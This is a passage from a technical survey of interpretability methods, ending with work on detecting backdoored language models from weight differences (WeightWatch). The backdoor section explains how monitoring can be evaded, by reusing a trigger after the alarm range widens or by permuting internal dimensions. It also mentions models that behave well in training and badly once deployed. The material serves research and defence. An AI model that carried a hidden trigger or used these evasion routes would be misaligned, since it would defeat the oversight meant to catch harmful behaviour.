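Each set of transcoders did well under the conditions it was trained in and failed under the other. A faithful copy of an MLP layer would work in both, so the transcoders trained on inputs with errors must have partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. The decomposition performed consistently under both conditions, which is evidence in its favour, but it was trained with many kinds of random ablations, which resemble both conditions. It was also trained on about 26 times as much text as the transcoders, which used 500 million tokens.

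The interpretability comparison used an intruder test, in which a language model is given several passages that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. Parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features if importances below 0.1 counted as inactive. They scored better than the features of transcoders trained to preserve predictions.

The largest difference was in feature splitting, where a bigger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available parts. The number in use, counting any part active at least once in a million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders used nearly all their features at every dictionary size. The researchers also measured how many features had more than one close match in a larger dictionary, and found 57%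 in single-layer transcoders and 2.7% in the decomposition.

The second measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two decompositions that differ in their random starting point also have rather few close matches. The most similar pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions, compared with 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Parts that vary this much from run to run will seldom have two close matches, whether or not they split. This variation does not weaken the evidence from the steady number of parts in use.

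The instability also raises the question of whether the parts are the model's true mechanisms. Transcoders trained to preserve predictions were no more consistent, at 0.44 (single-layer) and 0.35 (cross-layer). Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two researchers could give different accounts of the same weights and both be correct.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of parts

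Transcoders replace only MLP layers, but parameter decomposition works on any weight matrix. Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the QK circuit. Leaving out the remainders, and with $x$ for the normalised input, a head's attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\;\big(u_c^\top R_{j-i}\, u_{c'}\big)\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $c$ runs over query parts and $c'$ over key parts, $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ are the sections of their output vectors that belong to this head, and $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The data-dependent interaction strength of a pair is its term in this sum for a given text, without the constant in front. The terms add up to the score, so a researcher can remove one pair and see how the attention changes.

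The middle factor contains only weights and the distance, which makes it the natural basis for a static measure. Its sign is arbitrary, though. Reversing both $u_c$ and $v_c$ leaves the part $u_c v_c^\top$ unchanged but reverses the sign of the middle factor. If that factor is 2, the pair raises attention when $v_c \cdot x_i$ and $v_{c'} \cdot x_j$ have the same sign and lowers it when they differ. The static interaction strength therefore takes one piece of information from data:

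$$\sigma_c\, \sigma_{c'}\; \lVert v_c \rVert\, \lVert v_{c'} \rVert\; u_c^\top R_{j-i}\, u_{c'}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the sign of the average value of $v_c \cdot x$ on tokens where the part is important. Bushnaq and colleagues then standardise the values within each head, because each head has its own softmax.

They used both measures to study attention to the previous token. One head in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on that token, and other heads in the layer also attend to it, but less. One query part in this layer is important on 96.7% of tokens, and one key part on 99.8%. In several heads, the static interaction between these two parts is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part made no visible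 difference.

Someone reading this layer head by head would have labelled one head as the previous-token head and perhaps overlooked the others. Large weights in several heads would be weak evidence by themselves, because each part covers all the heads of a layer by default and no term in the loss discourages it from spreading across them. The ablation is much stronger evidence. The heads seem to copy different things from the previous token, though the measurements of this were close to what random matrices would give.

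The two measures can also explain why a part that responds strongly may not matter. One query part in the same layer responds to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only after words like "it" or "there". The static measure links this query part to two key parts, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", so it has nothing to match unless one of those words appears earlier in the text. The data-dependent measure also showed that the mechanism is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

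### Tying parts to activation features

The adversarial method has to send its training signal through every layer after the matrix in question. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that this makes it hard to use on deep models. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition, trains on the output of the matrix itself. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder finds features in the residual stream, and feature $c$ switches part $c$ on or off:

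$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\, (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

with $g_c$ equal to 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. Training makes $\hat y$ match the matrix's true output $Wx$, and at the same time makes the features rebuild the activations. It does not require the parts to add up to $W$ or to survive arbitrary ablations.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on one matrix from each of three models, the largest of them Qwen3-8B, with about 32 active parts per token. They compared it with a transcoder adapted to a single matrix and with the adversarial method. The intruder test is the one described above, where chance is 0.2. For the editing test, they chose a feature from a separate sparse autoencoder, subtracted the parts with the largest effect on it from the weights, and measured what share of the total change in features fell on the chosen one. The table gives that share relative to removing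 random parts:

| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, activation-supported | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder test, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder test, adversarial | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing, activation-supported | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing, adversarial | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The adversarial method failed on the two larger models, where its parts were recognised no better than by chance and editing them worked no better than editing at random. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised its intruder score to 0.53 on GPT-2 small, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues call the penalty one of the most sensitive settings and advise tuning it for each model. A version that adjusted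 the penalty automatically did no better, so a poorly tuned penalty is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The ratios make the new method's edits look more precise than they are. On Qwen3-8B, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature. That is 6.7 times as much as with random parts, but the rest was spread over features that the edit should have left alone.

For a larger test, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for a known circuit, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To rank connections between parts, they multiplied the match between one part's writing direction and the next part's reading direction by how strongly the two are active together. This is almost the same calculation as the expected residual attribution for transcoder features. They found parts for the circuit's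 known steps, such as detecting that a name has occurred twice. In one head, subtracting one query part and one key part from the weights suppressed the attention that earlier work had described. Some parts were coarser than the known mechanism. For example, one represents "token following a name", where the circuit needs "token following John".

Cao and colleagues also argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. If a part is on exactly when $v_c \cdot x$ is positive, the formula becomes

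$$\hat y = \sum_c \text{ReLU}(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

which is a transcoder without biases, with $v_c$ as its encoder directions and $u_c$ as its decoder directions. The algebra is correct, but the argument needs a loose definition of decomposition, in which the parts do not have to add up to the weights. It also concerns a transcoder for one matrix. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole MLP layer, which has no single matrix for the parts to add up to.

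The condition that Cao and colleagues drop matters even for the earlier component $y = 2x_1 + 5x_2$, whose recorded inputs always have $x_1 = x_2$. Their loss is the same for a part with weights (3.5, 3.5) as for one with the true weights, (2, 5). In the adversarial method, the (3.5, 3.5) part would leave a remainder of (−1.5, 1.5), so the penalty on the remainder is lower for (2, 5).

Cao and colleagues did not require the parts to add up to the weights or to survive random ablations, because each requirement lowered their transcoder's scores. On Qwen3-8B, its intruder score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the first requirement and to 0.22 with the second. They still think the ablation test may provide useful properties, but say that adapting it properly would take considerable work. The intruder test measures only whether people or language models can recognise what activates a part, so the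 lower scores do not show that the parts were less faithful to the model.

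## Behaviour on inputs that nobody sampled

A fit can be wrong wherever its sample has no data, and *n* samples can't rule out an event rarer than about 3/*n*. Some researchers have measured the errors that actually occur when the text changes, and others have used the weights to make claims about inputs that nobody has run.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar strings

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent bracket still open. The trained models computed the nesting depth in the first layer and used it in the second to attend to the right bracket. Their accuracy was perfect on held-out strings like those in the training data,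 nearly perfect on new bracket patterns, and about 75% on strings with deeper nesting than in training.

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention using common interpretability tools. They recorded its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, then either kept only the few directions along which these vectors vary most or replaced each vector with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres. With four directions, out of a width of 32, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, their predictions differed considerably. With eight directions, the simplified model did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded, so a researcher who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

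The directions with the most variance carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is usually enough on familiar strings. The simplification drops finer distinctions because they account for little of the variance in the sample. The linear fit with weights 3.5 and 3.5 instead of 2 and 5 failed in the same way.

Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification that uses no data, replacing the softmax with a rule that gives all the attention to the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate and so overestimated the original's accuracy. An approximation can therefore differ from the original even when it is made without data, in this case because replacing the softmax changes the function the head computes.

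The gap also appeared in four-layer models that Friedman and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one head at a time, again using recorded keys and queries. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but showed no visible gap on Java with deeper nesting. The largest gaps came where the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Cutting one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. That head behaved like an induction head, the mechanism that researchers have read most successfully from weights.

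The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They suggest that including unusual strings in the sample might narrow the gap, but that would help only with the kinds of strings someone thought to include.

### Sparse autoencoders outside their data

Tests on sparse autoencoders are fewer and less direct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. It chose the best features using 2,000 examples from the SQuAD data set and tested them on other data sets. It also trained linear probes, classifiers that look for a single direction separating two groups of activations. The results varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on a set of equations, but on another set only a few of the top features matched the probe. Choosing features and training probes on a different set of questions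 for the same task could make all the results considerably worse.

This experiment tests whether a feature keeps its meaning on new data. The probes had similar trouble, although they don't use an autoencoder. The experiment does not measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar activations, or whether a transcoder still imitates its MLP layer on unfamiliar text. For transcoders, the nearest evidence is the request with scrambled spelling that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study how transformers handle inputs unlike their training data, and suggests that its findings could help detect such inputs.

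Rare properties are a related problem. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites the AxBench benchmark, in which detectors built from sparse autoencoders had an F1 score of 0.70 when half of the examples contained the concept and 0.24 when only 1% did. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged examples that are correct. Part of this drop comes from rarity alone. A detector that finds 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.84 on a balanced set and 0.14 when 1% of cases are true.

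### Proving a minimum accuracy from the weights

An exact reading covers every input, and in a small enough model it can support a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layer or normalisation. Running all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs gives each model's exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. The researchers wanted a much shorter calculation on the weights that proves a lower bound on this accuracy.

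The QK circuit gives larger numbers more attention, and increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. The current token hardly affects this pattern. The OV circuit copies the number the head attends to, and does so reliably for all but about the seven smallest numbers. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have almost no effect.

The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions, and an average can't be worse than its worst member. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that they only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input (7, 50, 23, 12), they check sequences such as (50, 7, 7, 12) and (50, 23, 23, 12). If the model is right on every such sequence with the same largest and last numbers, it is also right on the original. There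 are at most 64³ (262,144) combinations of three numbers, each with a few possible counts of the third number.

Shorter proofs avoid checking all combinations of three. They find the worst case for each part of the model separately, looking at no more than two numbers at a time, and add up the results:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
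| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with attention and direct path simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Check pairs, without an averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

Splitting the model into its circuits made the proof about four million times cheaper and cost less than five percentage points. Going further cost much more. To see why, suppose the margin by which the right answer wins is the sum of two terms, $A$ and $B$:

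| Last number | $A$ | $B$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 1 | 0 to 1 | at least 1 |
| large | 11 | −10 to −9 | at least 1 |

The sum is always positive, so the model is always right. But minimising each term separately gives 1 − 10 = −9, and the proof fails because it has combined a small last number with a large one, when no input has both. The averaging step in the table avoids this by moving the average of $B$ in each row to $A$. Then $A$ becomes 1.5 in both rows, what remains of $B$ is never below −0.5, and the bound is 1, which is correct.

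This remedy works only if we know how the terms depend on one another. The parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out have no known pattern, so a proof must assume that they combine in the worst way. Suppose a matrix multiplication adds up 64 small errors. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 8 times one error, but the worst case is 64 times. After three such multiplications, the worst case is 512 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. Their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

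More accurate explanations gave better guarantees. Some of the proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Guaranteed accuracy was higher for models where this was closer to true, even when the proofs were the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism. These proofs are a stricter test than most ablations because they set whatever the explanation omits to its most harmful value rather than to zero or an average.

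The method is far from applicable to language models. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with the OV circuit, even in this model, and they left MLP layers and normalisation to future work. A proof also needs a formal definition of the right answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for most tasks people give a language model.

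### Searching for rare outputs and extrapolating to them

When a proof isn't feasible, an estimate may still be possible. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating the probability that a model produces a particular token when that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial kinds of text in which each token is drawn independently, such as random Python tokens ending in a colon. Using 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of text, they found tokens that were the model's top prediction between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 model runs.

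One approach, importance sampling, looks for inputs that cause the output. It draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the output more likely than the original distribution $p$ does, and corrects for the difference:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(M(x) = t)\right]$$

Suppose the output $t$ appears only when one position holds a particular token, which has probability 0.0000001. If we raise that probability to one half, about half the sampled inputs produce the output. We give each of these a weight of 0.0000002, so the average over all samples is about 0.0000001, the correct value. But if the search never finds that token, the estimate is zero.

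Wu and Hilton tried two such searches, both guided by gradients. One adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole sequences, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that only work together.

Their other approach extrapolates from activations and does not need to find an input that triggers the token. They recorded the model's last vector on ordinary samples and split each one into a part $a$ along a chosen direction and a remainder $b$. They then combined every $a$ with every $b$, which turned 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and counted how many would produce the token. The unembedding weights determine exactly which vectors do so. The method assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent.

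Both searches did better than extrapolation, and all three methods did better than ordinary sampling. The position-by-position search worked best in the smaller models, and the random walk worked best in the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Search has a limit in principle, though. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A search could miss a harmful behaviour that depends on a secret password for the same reason.

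Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches and with how Wu and Hilton scored them. Searches often estimate a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's score is undefined at zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The extrapolation method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats uncorrelated parts of an activation vector as independent when they can still be dependent.

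Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activation vectors. At each stage, it keeps the vectors closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies around while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real activations. If one vector in ten survives each of eight stages, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised similarly, the method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method can be wrong if real activations near the event don't follow the fitted distribution.

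### Estimating from weights without samples

Wu and Hilton's paper came from the Alignment Research Center, which has since tried to avoid sampling altogether. This is easy for a single neuron. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, then $3x_1 + 4x_2$ is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, and the average output of $\text{ReLU}(3x_1 + 4x_2)$ is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. Estimating this average from 10,000 random samples would typically give an error of about 0.03.

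The next layer is harder because its inputs are sums of ReLU outputs and are no longer exactly Gaussian. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that would all be zero for a Gaussian. The method calculates exactly how a matrix multiplication changes the cumulants and approximates how a nonlinear function changes them. It starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and works through the layers to the output, without running the network on any input.

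They proved that this is more efficient than sampling for wide networks of fixed depth with random weights. For an error of about $\varepsilon$ in a network of width $n$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and their best algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and small enough errors. In experiments with ReLU networks that had four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

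The advantage is greater for events too rare to appear in the samples. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new algorithm used about as much computation as $N$ samples and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than $1/N$ with an error of less than 30%. These estimates cover inputs that nobody sampled, but only for a stated input distribution, here a Gaussian.

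The networks are also untrained, and the method depends on this. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small and nearly independent terms, so the higher cumulants stay small and the algorithm can drop most of them. Training can make some of them large. For example, if two independent values are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a third is their product, then all three have a mean of zero and every pair is uncorrelated. An estimate from means and covariances alone would give a probability of 1/8 that all three are +1, as if they were independent, but the true probability is 1/4.

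The Alignment Research Center expects that a trained network will need additional information, built up during training, about which of these higher terms to track. Its *Competing with sampling* reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. The additional information could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. Most work on reading weights instead looks for explanations that people can follow.

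The post also distinguishes sharply between estimating from structure and estimating from samples. Suppose an estimator has only a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. It runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone relying on samples would estimate an average of 1, but an estimator relying on structure should output $100/2^n$, because it has no argument that the other inputs behave like those 100.

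Such a strict rule makes the quality of the structural argument very important. The post gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are assumed to be independent, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸. If the same unusual input tends to cause all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times larger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* outlines the Alignment Research Center's long-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small, so errors of this kind would matter a great deal.

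### Monitoring with the difference between two sets of weights

Weights already have a practical use for detecting behaviour that ordinary samples miss, if someone has fine-tuned a model and the original is available. Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the original weights from the new ones and apply a singular value decomposition to the difference:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

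If fine-tuning repeatedly trains a matrix on a single input vector $v$, every gradient step changes the matrix by some vector times $v^\top$, so the total change has rank one. This change adds a component along one new direction to the matrix's output when an input resembles $v$. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, but the largest terms of the decomposition may still point to the main things the model has learned.

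Their method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 largest output directions $u_i$ from each attention output matrix and each MLP output matrix. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction. A later input raises an alarm if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range. The directions come from the weights alone and the ranges come from data. With $t$ directions and $n$ ordinary conversations, the expected rate of false alarms is at most about $2t/n$, because a new conversation has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4%. The measured rates were lower:

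| What fine-tuning added | Cases flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, small add-on to the weights | 100% for four trigger types, 67% for a fifth | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Backdoor, all weights changed | 93% to 100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, poisoned human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Removal of facts about Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Removal of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
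| Removal of harmful content by a "circuit breaker" | 95% | 0.9% |

The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests that contain a secret trigger. In an experiment on one such model, the directions of largest variation in the activations separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only 10. One direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, and finding it required no triggered prompts.

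Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, but their table also includes a result of 67%. They attribute it to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and so widened the recorded ranges. When they trained a similar model with invented trigger words, the share of prompts that WeightWatch flagged rose from 27% to 53%, but the share of completed replies rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore seem to explain only part of the weak detection.

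WeightWatch detects a trigger only when somebody uses it. The recorded range also widens after each alarm, so a second use of the same trigger can pass as normal unless someone acted on the first alarm. A version that doesn't need the original model's weights, and uses the tuned weights directly, detected triggers perfectly on some models and was close to guessing on others. An attacker who knows the method could reorder the model's internal dimensions so that subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones gives a meaningless result, although the unusually large difference would be suspicious. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a million ordinary requests produce 5,000 false alarms, so if another ten requests contain a trigger, only about one alarm in 500 is real.

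### Alarms about inputs that can't occur

Analysing a component on every possible input can turn up dangerous outputs that no text can cause. Suppose a component computes $5x_1 - 4x_2$, and its two inputs are always equal and lie between −1 and 1. Its output then also stays between −1 and 1. But over all pairs of inputs in that range, the output can reach 9, at (1, −1). If we count any output above 2 as dangerous, a complete analysis of this component's weights will lead us to call it dangerous. To learn that the two inputs are always equal, we have to analyse the earlier parts of the network.

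Gross and colleagues avoid this problem at the input, because their proofs start from tokens and every sequence of four numbers is possible. The problem reappears within the shorter proofs, as in the example that combined a small last number with a large one. Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unproved, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation has a similar weakness, because it can combine parts of activation vectors from two different texts and count a result that no text produces.

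The choice of input distribution can also cause false alarms. To detect models that behave well during training and badly once in use, Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution wide enough to include any input the model might later receive. Most of such a distribution would be text that nobody writes, and a model may respond to nonsense in almost any way. They note that a catastrophe would therefore have to be defined strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident, perhaps as a long series of actions that succeeds in causing harm rather than a single forbidden word.

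These alarms matter more for some uses than others. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that overestimates, while someone with limited time to investigate may prefer one with less bias.

Who chooses the inputs also matters. The direct weight from "IN" to "utions" looks like a false alarm on ordinary text, where "utions" never follows "IN". But masks calculated from a bilinear network's eigenvectors caused errors through edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, so an attacker can exploit connections that ordinary data rarely activates. An attacker who can only send text is still more limited than an analysis of one component assumes, because they can choose any sequence of tokens but can't place an arbitrary vector in the residual stream. To separate real dangers from impossible ones, a researcher would need to know which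 vectors token sequences can produce, and there are too many sequences to try them all.
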